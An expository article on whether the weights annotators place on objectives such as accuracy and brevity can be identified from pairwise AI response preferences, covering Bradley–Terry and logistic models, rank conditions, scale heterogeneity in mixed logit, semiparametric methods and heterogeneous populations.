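# Can the weights people put on different objectives be identified from which AI response they preferred?

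## Turning choices between responses into weights

Preference data show which of two AI responses a person liked better. Companies and research groups that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect these data in bulk. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user, reads a prompt (the request to the system) and two responses, then picks one. The record usually includes the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice.

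Comparison is popular because it takes little effort. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal answer, and that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer to copy. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises checking a recent source. The annotator picked the longer response. It was more accurate, since Zuma had left office in 2018, but it was also more cautious and more polite, and any of these properties could have determined the choice.

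An attribute is a property on which responses can be scored, such as accuracy, harmlessness or length. An objective is an attribute that annotators are supposed to care about, or that researchers think they care about. The question is whether a large collection of choices between responses is enough to reveal how much each objective counted. The choices don't include attribute scores, which have to come from another source, such as a human rater, a word count or another model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same limit for rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria. One cannot work out which criteria a response met just from knowing that the rubric favoured it, even though the criteria that two responses meet determine which one the rubric favours.

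The weights can be used to audit a dataset. A developer who trains on it adopts its annotators' trade-offs, and may want to know beforehand whether they rewarded accuracy or length. The weights can also be used to build a reward, the number that a system learns to maximise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Designers often set the weights of a multi-objective reward by hand. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead inferred them from choices and used them to blend several specialised models into one. With 100 choices from each simulated user, the blend beat an equal-weight blend in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories.

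Weights also help predict choices between responses that nobody has compared yet. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), refitting a rubric's weights on 13,639 pairs of attempts by coding agents raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 new pairs. The task reward determined the correct order, rather than a human choice, but the fitting problem is the same. Good prediction on familiar pairs is weaker evidence for the weights than it seems, as the worked example below shows.

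### From scores to choice probabilities

Suppose someone has scored responses A and B on K attributes. The attribute difference d₁ is A's score on the first attribute minus B's score on it, and so on up to dₖ. If an annotator picks A with probability p, the odds of that pick are p/(1 − p). The additive model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the differences:

log[p/(1 − p)] = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

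A weight is the change in the log-odds when its attribute difference rises by one unit. Dividing one weight by another gives a trade-off ratio, which is how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of the other. If z is the sum on the right, then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at z = 0 and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

The curve comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference between their scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strength and to the 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named. In sport, each player has one score and plays many matches. But most AI responses appear in a single comparison, and separate scores for them couldn't be used for new responses,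 so researchers make the score a function of the prompt and the response. A neural network trained on preference data to compute this score is called a reward model. The additive model instead computes the score as a weighted sum of attributes, and fitting it is, as Liu and colleagues observe, ordinary logistic regression on attribute differences.

So the additive model is the Bradley–Terry model plus an assumption about what the scores consist of. The Bradley–Terry model alone already rules out cycles in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

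Differences between scores can't identify any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone. Suppose the score of a response is f(x) plus the weighted sum of its attributes, where f(x) is any quantity that depends only on the prompt x, such as how pleasant the topic is. Both responses answer the same prompt, so f(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of any number of responses, because the factor exp(f(x)) appears in every numerator and denominator and cancels.

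Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether annotators like answers to medical questions more than poems, but they can show whether accuracy counts for more in medical answers, because the product of "medical" and "accuracy" still differs between the two responses. Comparing responses across kinds of task requires preferences collected across those kinds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

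### What the choices identify

In economics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected, together with the model, would leave only one possible value for it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys more than two dozen uses of "identification" and finds this idea behind them. Estimation comes afterwards and concerns how close one can get to that value with the data available. Paying annotators for more comparisons of the same kind reduces estimation error, but it does not help if even unlimited comparisons of that kind would leave several values possible.

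With unlimited preference data, we would know p for every combination of attribute differences that occurs. Most datasets record only one choice per pair of responses, which is too little to estimate p for that pair alone. Researchers instead estimate p by pooling pairs with similar attribute differences, which is reliable only if the attributes left out of the model don't bias the estimate.

Suppose an annotator puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, where a higher brevity score means a shorter response. When response A is one unit more accurate than response B and equally brief, the log-odds of choosing A are 2, so the annotator prefers A 88.1% of the time. When A is one unit briefer and equally accurate, the log-odds are 1 and the annotator prefers A 73.1% of the time. A researcher can recover both weights from these percentages, because log(0.881/0.119) is 2 and log(0.731/0.269)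 is 1.

Now suppose that in every pair the more accurate response is also briefer, and by the same number of units. With both differences equal to d, the log-odds are 2d + 1d = 3d, so the researcher learns only that the weights add up to 3. The four sets of weights below fit such data equally well. Each is shown with its prediction for a conflict pair, in which one response is better on one objective and the other response is better on another.

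| Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | A wins when one unit better on both | A wins when one unit more accurate and one unit less brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0 | 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% |

All four would score the same on a test using held-out pairs from the same source. Their predictions differ only when a new model starts to write long, accurate answers or short, wrong ones. Real attributes are seldom perfectly correlated, though they can come close, as two of the objectives in the UltraFeedback dataset do.

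"The weights" can also mean several things, some easier to identify than others. The sign of a weight shows whether more of an attribute helps or hurts a response, all else equal. The sign is enough for many audits. For example, if a dataset is meant to reward accuracy, a positive weight on length is a useful finding even if its size is unknown.

The order of the weights depends on the units used to measure each attribute. If a researcher measures brevity in steps of a hundred words instead of ten, its weight rises tenfold and may overtake the weight on accuracy, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shen and colleagues deal with this by standardising every attribute score (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before they infer weights. A larger weight then means a larger effect per standard deviation. But the standard deviation depends on the pool of responses,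 so a different pool could reverse the order.

Trade-off ratios also depend on units, but harmlessly. A ratio of 2:1 means that one unit of accuracy makes up for losing two units of brevity, and changing the units changes the numbers but not the trade-off they describe.

Doubling both weights, to 4 and 2, leaves every trade-off unchanged but makes the annotator much more consistent: a one-unit accuracy advantage wins 98.2% of choices instead of 88.1%. This common multiplier is called the scale. Suppose an annotator adds a random error to the weighted sum and picks A if the total is positive. Doubling both the weights and the spread of the error then changes none of the choices. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the spread by convention, so the size of a weight measures concern relative to noise, and a low value may mean that the annotator cares little or reads carelessly. For the same reason,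 weights from two people are hard to compare when one chooses more consistently than the other.

Shen and colleagues divide the weights by a temperature, a number that rises as choices become more random, and note that multiplying the weights and temperature by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged. They then require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. In a survey, Lewbel distinguishes a free normalisation, which picks one of several equivalent descriptions, from a restriction that rules out some possibilities. Requiring the weights to sum to one is a free normalisation if only their ratios matter, but requiring them to be non-negative is a restriction because it excludes an annotator who dislikes one of the attributes.

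A wrong S-curve also affects the ratios between weights less than their absolute size. Lewbel shows that when a researcher does not know the shape of the curve linking the weighted sum to the probability, the data can identify the weights at best up to scale, meaning only their ratios. A wrong guess about the shape can then make the estimated absolute size wrong even where the ratios remain identifiable. Ratios are enough for ranking finished responses, but not for every decision. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is, which a ranking of the outcomes does not show.

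### Annotators who never waver

A moderately erratic annotator is better than a perfectly consistent one for learning the ratios between weights from a fixed set of pairs. In the worked example, the percentages 88.1% and 73.1% differed because of the weights. Without noise, both would be 100%, and that information would be lost. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also treats structured noise as a source of information about rewards.

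If an annotator chooses without noise, each choice gives an inequality on the weights. Choosing A means that the weighted sum of differences is positive, or zero if ties are allowed. Suppose the annotator chooses a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit less brief than the alternative, so the differences are (1, −1). Then the weight on accuracy exceeds the weight on brevity. If the same annotator rejects a response with differences (1, −3), the weight on accuracy is less than three times the weight on brevity. Together, the two choices imply that both weights are positive and that the ratio of the accuracy weight to the brevity weight is between 1 and 3. Weights of 2 and 1 satisfy this, as do 200 and 100, or 2.9 and 1.

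Each choice divides the space of possible weights with a flat surface and rules out the weights on one side. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes choices this way for a robot learning which paths a user likes. The weights that remain after all the choices form the feasible set. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never moves a point across one of these surfaces, so noiseless choices can't reveal the weights' absolute size. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) therefore fixes the length of the weight vector at one and tries to learn only its direction.

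Another question narrows the range if the ratio at which the two responses tie lies inside it. If the ratio is known to be between 1 and 3, a pair with differences (1, −0.5) doesn't help, since every remaining set of weights favours A, and neither does (1, −5), since every remaining set favours B. A pair with differences (1, −1.5) does help, because the choice shows whether the ratio is above or below 1.5.

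Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, turn this into a procedure for specifying rewards in tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules, where trying out policies is costly or dangerous. They ask for preferences between imagined outcomes described only by their attributes. For each candidate pair, their noiseless method computes the lowest and highest weighted sum that the feasible set allows. If the two have the same sign, the pair is uninformative and scores zero. Otherwise its score is the gap between them, and they ask about the pair with the highest score. They only consider pairs that differ on at most two attributes, which they guess are easier to judge.

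Their method also accepts ties, which are more informative than choices because they give an equation instead of an inequality. If the annotator calls a pair with differences (1, −2) a tie, the first objective's weight is exactly twice the second's. People who say "about equal" probably mean that the responses are close, not exactly equal, so in practice the equation holds only approximately.

The range of possible weights narrows quickly when the questions can be chosen freely. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves that, without noise, repeated halving estimates m weights to within an error ε using a number of questions that grows like m log(√m/ε). In the two-attribute example, ten well-chosen questions would shrink the interval from a width of 2 to about 0.002. Ordinary preference datasets don't allow this choice, because their pairs are whatever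 the models happened to write. If no pair has differences between (1, −1) and (1, −3), the ratio could still be anywhere between 1 and 3, no matter how many preferences are collected.

A logistic regression fitted to such picks returns definite numbers, which obscures the problem. If some set of weights predicts every pick correctly, doubling those weights moves all the predicted probabilities closer to 100% and improves the fit, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow without limit. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same unlimited growth in reward models trained on one pick per pair. Fang and colleagues mention the usual solution, a penalty on large values, which guarantees a single finite answer. The size of the fitted weights then depends more on the penalty than on the annotator.

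### Which pairs a dataset needs

With noisy choices and the additive model, the choices identify the weights exactly when the pairs' difference vectors span all K dimensions. Two candidate sets of weights, w and w′, give the same probability for a pair with difference vector d exactly when (w − w′) · d = 0. If the difference vectors span all K dimensions, this cannot hold for every pair unless w and w′ are equal. Equivalently, the average of ddᵀ over the pairs must be invertible, where ddᵀ is the K-by-K table of products of the differences with one another. When this rank condition holds, Lewbel gives the weights as the inverse of that average multiplied by the average of d times the log-odds.

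The condition requires that no attribute difference be a fixed linear combination of the others across the whole dataset. It fails if an attribute never differs within a pair, or if accuracy and brevity always differ by the same amount. In the second case, the data cannot detect a disagreement of (1, −1) between two sets of weights, because adding any amount to one weight and subtracting it from the other changes no prediction.

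The number of comparisons is a poor guide to whether the condition holds. Shen and colleagues prove that n comparisons inform at most n directions in the space of weights. Their radiology task has 29 attributes whose weights sum to one, which leaves 28 directions, so ten comparisons leave at least 18 untested. Their method still produces a full set of weights with ranges around them. In simulations over their three tasks, the 90% ranges for weights divided by temperature contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. But those simulations drew the true weights from the same prior distribution that the method assumes. The estimates in the untested directions depend on that prior, which may not match a real user's weights.

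The rank condition also does not require conflict pairs. Suppose a dataset has only two kinds of pair, with differences (1, 1) and (2, 1) in accuracy and brevity, so that A is better on both attributes every time. The log-odds are 3 and 5. Subtracting gives a weight of 2 on accuracy, and hence 1 on brevity. In principle, this identifies the trade-off even though nobody in the data faced one. The inference depends entirely on the additive model and on the exact shape of the S-curve near its top, where A wins 95.3% and 99.3% of the time.

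How much a finite dataset can deliver is the business of the information matrix. For the additive model it is

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

with one term for each comparison i. Its inverse gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights in large samples. Each term has two factors. The product dᵢdᵢᵀ records which directions the pair tests, and how strongly. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of the pick. It peaks at 0.25 when the annotator is torn and falls to about 0.01 when one response wins 99% of the time, so a lopsided comparison can be worth a twenty-fifth of a close one with the same differences. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare it to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either.

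The formula gives the following standard errors (the typical size of the estimation error) for the annotator with weights 2 and 1, under three designs of 1,000 comparisons each.

| 500 comparisons of each kind, differences in (accuracy, brevity) | A wins | Error in accuracy weight | Error in brevity weight | Error in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 88.1% and 73.1% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
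| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 95.3% and 99.3% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| (1, −1) and (1, −2) | 73.1% and 50.0% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

All three designs meet the rank condition. But with the pairs that never conflict, the error in the ratio is about as large as the ratio itself, so even after a thousand comparisons the researcher is unsure which attribute matters more. The conflict pairs give the best estimate of the ratio, but not of either individual weight.

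Increasing the difference between responses raises one factor and lowers the other, so larger differences are not always more informative. For this annotator, a pair that differs only in accuracy is most informative at a difference of about 1.2 units, where A wins 92% of the time. At 3 units, it is only a fifth as informative. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to send to annotators, on two datasets and three language models. Some rules favoured only close calls, and others favoured only varied differences. The strongest and most stable were two rules from the classical theory of experiments, which balance both by making the information matrix as large as possible.

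All of this assumes that annotators add up weighted differences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when they don't, the fit settles on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The fitted weights therefore depend on the mix of pairs, even when the annotators are the same. Suppose the first unit of accuracy adds 2 to the log-odds that someone prefers a response, and the second adds only 1. A dataset of one-unit differences yields a weight of 2, and a dataset of two-unit differences yields 1.5. People who follow strict priorities, such as those in studies of kidney allocation, depart much further from the model, but logistic regression still produces weights for them.

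## Consumer choice models: what can be learned when people differ

Most preference datasets pool many annotators, who may want different things, or may want the same things but choose with different amounts of care. The additive model described so far uses a single set of weights for everyone. Economists faced the same problem when studying how shoppers choose products and commuters choose routes. Their standard tool is the mixed logit, which is the additive model with weights that vary from person to person. The researcher estimates how the weights are distributed, including their averages, spread and correlations.

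In this example, three annotators judge responses on accuracy and brevity. Ana puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, Ben 4 and 2, and Carla 1 and 2. The table gives the share of choices in which each picks response A.

| Difference in (accuracy, brevity) | Ana (2, 1) | Ben (4, 2) | Carla (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88.1% | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| (0, 1) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| (1, −1) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
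| (1, −2) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.7% |

Ana and Ben make the same trade-off, since both are torn when gaining one unit of accuracy means losing two units of brevity. Ben chooses more consistently, though. Carla has different tastes. With enough choices from each of them, a researcher could recover all six weights and see that Ben's are exactly double Ana's. But the researcher could not tell from the choices whether Ben cares more about accuracy and brevity or is less swayed by things the scores leave out.

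### The dispute over scale

Mixed logits usually assume that weights follow a normal distribution. By the 2000s some researchers suspected that much of the variation they found was really variation in scale, with all of a person's weights moving up or down together. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model with room for both. Person n's weight on attribute k is

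wₙₖ = σₙmₖ + [γ + (1 − γ)σₙ]eₙₖ

Here mₖ is the typical weight, eₙₖ is the person's deviation from it, and σₙ is a positive multiplier that the person applies to every attribute. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the multiplier also scales the deviations. If all the deviations are zero, people differ only in scale. If every multiplier is 1, the model is an ordinary mixed logit.

Models with a varying multiplier beat the ordinary mixed logit on all ten datasets, judged by two criteria that penalise extra parameters. They also handled extreme consumers better, both those who chose almost at random and those who nearly followed a lexicographic rule, which means choosing by the most important attribute and turning to the next only when the first is tied.

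Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, agreed that people probably differ in consistency, but argued that such a model cannot measure this. Choices depend only on the product of a person's scale and underlying weights, so the data can reveal only the distribution of that product. A shared multiplier makes all the weights large for some people and small for others, so the weights become correlated, and a mixed logit with freely correlated weights can already represent that. When the extra multiplier improves the fit, the reason may just be that a normal variable times a lognormal one (a variable whose logarithm is normal) has a more flexible distribution than a normal variable alone.

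Their demonstration used 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes that differed in travel time and cost. The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits these choices, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| What varies between people | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −11,378.7 |
| Scale only | 3 | −10,257.3 |
| Correlated normal weights | 5 | −9,654.0 |
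| Correlated normal weights, plus scale | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Correlated lognormal weights | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Uncorrelated lognormal weights, plus scale | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Correlated lognormal weights, plus scale | 6 | −9,323.9 |

With normal weights, adding a separate scale improves the log-likelihood by 307, which earlier researchers would have taken as proof that scale varies. With lognormal weights, the improvement almost disappears. A product of lognormals is lognormal, so the last three rows describe the same distribution of weights, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error. Yet the model in the sixth row explains the correlation by large differences in consistency, while the model in the fifth has no separate scale. More choices of this kind could not show which explanation is right.

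In the second row, allowing people to differ only in scale cut the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 37.91 kroner to 8.65. A wrong assumption about how people differ can therefore distort ratios of weights too, such as this trade-off between time and money.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain where correlations between weights might come from. Some buyers of efficient appliances respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, which makes the weights on the two positively correlated. Others favour rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers the correlation. Differences in how consistently people choose raise it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would be the net result of all three, and we cannot tell from the data how much each contributes.

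With K attributes there are K(K − 1)/2 correlations to estimate, so ten attributes have 45. The generalized model usually has one parameter for all of them. Suppose half the annotators have weights (1, 2) and half have (4, 3). The two groups disagree about which attribute matters more, but both weights are larger in the second group, so the single parameter would reflect a difference in scale.

The generalized model can still be useful. Hess and Train cite tests by Keane and Wasi on ten datasets, in which simpler patterns of correlation were often adequate, though the best pattern varied between datasets. Hess and Train object to how the results are interpreted. A researcher who finds that the one-parameter version fits as well as the full one can say that the correlations are consistent with scale alone producing them, but not that scale alone did produce them.

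If the data identify the distribution of weights, they also identify the distribution of ratios between weights, and so how much people disagree about trade-offs. They don't show whether large weights come from strong concern or from little noise in people's choices.

To go further, researchers need information from outside the choices. Hess and Rose suggest linking scale to measured features of the person or the task, or measuring engagement with the survey separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) takes the first approach for AI feedback, multiplying the difference between two responses' rewards by a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age. Part of the scale function is fixed in advance and the rest is fitted. The fixed part must not be zero, because then doubling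 the scale and halving the reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The fitted part must also be unable to reproduce the fixed part. If both contain a constant, for example, the ambiguity returns.

Their model gives everyone the same reward, and so the same trade-offs. If older annotators like longer answers, the model can only describe them as more or less rational than the others. It allows a negative scale for people who tend to pick the response with the lower reward, and treats them as inexpert or hostile, but someone with the opposite tastes would make the same choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) more carefully avoids assuming that a scale fitted to preference data measures annotation noise, since disagreement can reflect unclear tasks or legitimate differences.

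### Comparing groups

Suppose a company fits the additive model separately to experts and to crowd workers, and gets Ben's weights for the experts and Ana's for the crowd. The ratio of the weights is 2:1 in both groups, because dividing one weight by another cancels any multiplier they share. It would therefore be wrong to report that experts care twice as much about accuracy. Ratios, unlike raw weights, can be compared across groups, provided that the attributes have the same units in both.

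Researchers often allow for this by giving both groups the same weights and multiplying one group's by a scale factor. The other group is the baseline, with a factor of 1. The choice of baseline is arbitrary and does not affect the fit, but Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show that it can change the published conclusion. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people. Group A cared about four attributes, with weights in the proportions 1, −1, 4 and −4. Group B ignored the first two attributes and chose more erratically. Once scale could vary, a standard test showed no sign that the groups' preferences differed (p = 0.9995).

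With group A as the baseline, all four attributes had statistically significant weights, and group B appeared to have the same weights multiplied by a scale of 0.32. With B as the baseline, the first two weights were no longer significant. Someone who saw only the first analysis would wrongly conclude that everyone cares about all four attributes. More data would eventually reveal the error, because B's weights of zero on the first two attributes differ from weights a third the size of A's. This is therefore an estimation problem, unlike the dispute over scale, but 5,000 choices per group were not enough to prevent it.

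A group that chooses at random is an extreme case. Davis and colleagues took a real survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine life and picked out 68 who seemed to answer randomly. The test still could not reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that these 68 had the same preferences as the others. The model fit their answers by shrinking their scale to about 0.00000002, and at a scale that close to zero it predicts nearly random choices whatever people's preferences are.

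They recommend publishing the scale factor and the rescaled weights for every group. The precision of the factor matters more than its size, because if the factor were known exactly, rescaling would multiply each weight and its standard error by the same number, and no attribute would gain or lose statistical significance.

Ratios can become very large when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. Hess and Train point out that if this weight follows a normal distribution, which always includes values near zero, the average ratio doesn't exist. For annotators who hardly care about brevity, it is safer to report a range for how much brevity they would give up for accuracy, or to divide instead by the weight on an attribute that everyone clearly values.

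### Without the logistic curve

Pooling Ana's and Ben's choices gives the wrong ratio of weights, even though they agree on every trade-off. Together they pick the response that is one unit more accurate 93.1% of the time, and the one that is one unit briefer 80.6% of the time. The log-odds are 2.61 and 1.42, which gives a ratio of 1.83 instead of 2. The error arises because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a logistic curve, and the average of two logistic curves with different slopes is not logistic.

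But the pair with differences (1, −2) is still a tie for both of them, so it is a tie for the pool. Maximum score, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975, relies on facts like this. It assumes only that people pick A more than half the time when the weighted sum of differences is positive, and less than half the time when it is negative. The researcher then looks for the weights that make the sign of this sum agree with as many choices as possible. The noise can have any shape and can be greater for some pairs than others, say because long responses are tiring to read.

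In return, the method uses only whether a choice probability is above or below 50%, so it recovers the ratios of the weights but not their scale. Pairs in which one response is better on both attributes reveal only the signs of the weights, and a few kinds of conflict pair only confine the ratio to a range, as with an annotator who never wavers. To find the exact ratio, the researcher needs an attribute whose difference varies continuously through the point where the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. The standard proof requires a stronger condition: the difference in one attribute that people care about must be able to take any value, however large, whatever the differences in the other attributes. Length in words comes close to meeting this condition, but attributes such as a safe/unsafe label do not, and they usually leave a range of ratios. Halving the error also takes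 about eight times as much data, compared with four times for logistic regression.

A single-index model assumes more and recovers the ratios more efficiently. It assumes that the probability of picking A is an unknown increasing function of the weighted sum, and that this function is the same for every pair, so all levels of probability carry information about the weights. If A is chosen 93.1% of the time when it has either a one-unit advantage in accuracy or a two-unit advantage in brevity, the two weighted sums must be equal, so accuracy has twice the weight. Ana and Ben's pooled choices show this pattern, and the ratio can be found without knowing the function's shape. With continuous attributes, the ratio can also be found from how quickly the probability changes as each attribute difference changes. This rate is the slope of the function times the attribute's weight, so dividing the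 rate for one attribute by the rate for another at the same point cancels the slope and leaves the ratio of their weights.

Econometricians have several ways to fit such a model. Han's method pairs comparisons in which the annotator picked A with comparisons in which the annotator did not, and looks for the weights that most often give the first comparison in each pair the higher sum. Klein and Spady's method estimates the curve along with the weights, and its estimates are as precise as the assumptions allow.

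Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies the idea to training language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, assumes the logistic curve. Kallus leaves the curve unknown and shows that the index is then how much more likely the trained model makes each response than the original model did. The scale of the reward remains unidentified, but if the developer fixes how far the trained model may move from the original, rewards that differ only in scale lead to the same trained model.

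A neural network's index need not be a weighted sum, so another condition must rule out distorted versions of it. Kallus uses prompts with at least three possible responses. If the first response scores u more than the second, and the second scores v more than the third, then the first must score u + v more than the third. Any distortion m of the score differences must therefore satisfy m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v), and the only increasing functions that do so throughout the relevant range are multiples of u. The responses must be varied enough to produce every u in that range along with every small v. The data must also be able to contain all three pairs, though each annotator still compares only two responses at a time.

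In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs and ten possible responses per prompt, DPO did well when the true curve was logistic and got worse the further the curve was from logistic. Kallus's version of the Klein–Spady method did best throughout. But the method is meant to produce a good model, not to explain people's choices, so it doesn't need to separate attributes that always rise together.

Single-index methods also require everyone to have the same ratios between weights. They can fit Ana and Ben with one curve, but Carla's ratios require a different index.

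### One choice from each person

Suppose each annotator judges only one pair of responses. In one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C, and the other half rank them C, A, B. In both populations, preferences split evenly on every pair.

| Population | Each of the three pairs | First choice among all three |
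|---|---|---|
| Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half B-A-C, half C-A-B | 50–50 | B 50%, C 50% |
| Everyone picks at random | 50–50 | A, B and C 33% each |

B is nobody's favourite in the first population, but it is the favourite of half the people in the second. Asking people a single question with three options would reveal this difference, but pairwise choices would not, however many were collected.

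Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that the distribution of weights cannot be identified from one pairwise choice per person, even with infinitely many people. If half the annotators have weights w and the other half have −w, every pair of responses splits them evenly whatever w is, because the logistic curve is symmetric.

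They then apply a 2012 theorem by Fox and co-authors, under which one choice per person is enough if each person picks the best of at least three responses. The theorem assumes logistic choice with additive weights and adds three conditions. First, the moments of the distribution of weights (the average weight, the average squared weight and so on) must be finite and must not grow too fast, which holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions. Second, each response's attribute scores must be able to take every combination of values in some region around zero, which fails for attributes with only a few levels. Third, people's weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see, which is doubtful on platforms where users write their own prompts.

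Their experiment used simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made a single choice. Their method sorts people into types and trains a model for each type. With two options, the best models for the two opposite types predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly. With three options, both figures were 58.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types labelled reached 76.0% and 77.3%. So a third option helped in a case designed to make pairs fail, but one choice per person was still a poor basis for sorting people.

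*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result without attributes. In its model, people's scores for a fixed list of items follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlations show whether people who like one item tend to like another. With three items, four unknown numbers affect choices, and the three pairs give only three percentages, which are too few to determine them. The six possible rankings give five independent percentages, and the paper proves that rankings identify the model for three or more items. The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items. That is manageable for a menu or a film catalogue, but most AI responses are new and appear only once, so attributes are needed to link them.

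### When pairs are enough after all

Econometricians have proved that choices between two options can identify a whole distribution of weights. This seems to contradict Chidambaram and colleagues, but the difference comes from annotators with opposite weights. The combined choices of an annotator with weights w and another with weights −w look like those of two people tossing coins. If attribute differences vary continuously around zero and the logistic curve is correct, the number of annotators who cancel out in this way is essentially all that pairwise data cannot identify. The slope of the pooled curve at zero gives the average weight, and its higher odd derivatives give the third moments, the fifth and so on. The even derivatives are zero for every population. The odd moments determine how many more people have weights w than −w, but not how many have each.

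The ambiguity disappears if everybody likes one particular attribute. For example, if everybody prefers accurate answers, no two people can have exactly opposite preferences, even if they disagree completely about length. Ichimura and Thompson (1998), who study choices between two options, impose a restriction of this kind by requiring all the weights to lie in one half of the space.

If the logistic curve is right, pairwise data can distinguish, for example, a population split evenly between Ana and Carla from one in which everyone has weights of 1.5 and 1.5. Both populations pick a response that is one unit better on both attributes 95.3% of the time, and both split evenly when it is one unit more accurate and one unit less brief. But when the response is two units more accurate and one unit less brief, the mixed population picks it 72.6% of the time and the uniform one 81.8%.

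The curve matters less when the attribute differences cover a wide enough range. Suppose people choose without noise and all value accuracy. Response A is one unit less brief than B, and the researcher gradually increases A's advantage in accuracy, t. A person switches to A when t exceeds their brevity weight divided by their accuracy weight, so the share choosing A at each t is the share of people whose ratio is below t. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the share would jump to two thirds at t = 0.5 and to 100% at t = 2. If choices are noisy, the jumps blur, and the researcher must also vary the brevity difference to separate noise from taste.

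Allen and Rehbeck, in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, distinguish earlier results that need an attribute that can take extreme values from those that assume a known form for the noise, including the Fox theorem. They avoid both requirements, but assume that the noise is independent of the weights and that each option has attributes that affect only its own appeal. All of these results rely heavily on attributes. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, leave attributes out and find that even choices from many different sets of options only narrow down how many people hold each ranking.

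### More than one choice from each person

Another remedy is to ask each person for several comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough comparisons from one person identify that person's weights, provided the comparisons meet the rank condition. This is practical for five attributes but not for the thousands of features inside a reward model, because the number of varied comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of weights.

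Even two answers from the same person to the same question help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of responses on which votes split 50–50 and give three possible explanations: everyone is unsure, two camps firmly disagree, or people see no difference and the form makes them choose. Anonymous votes fit all three equally well. Repeated votes by the same person separate the second explanation from the others, because people in firm camps choose the same response each time.

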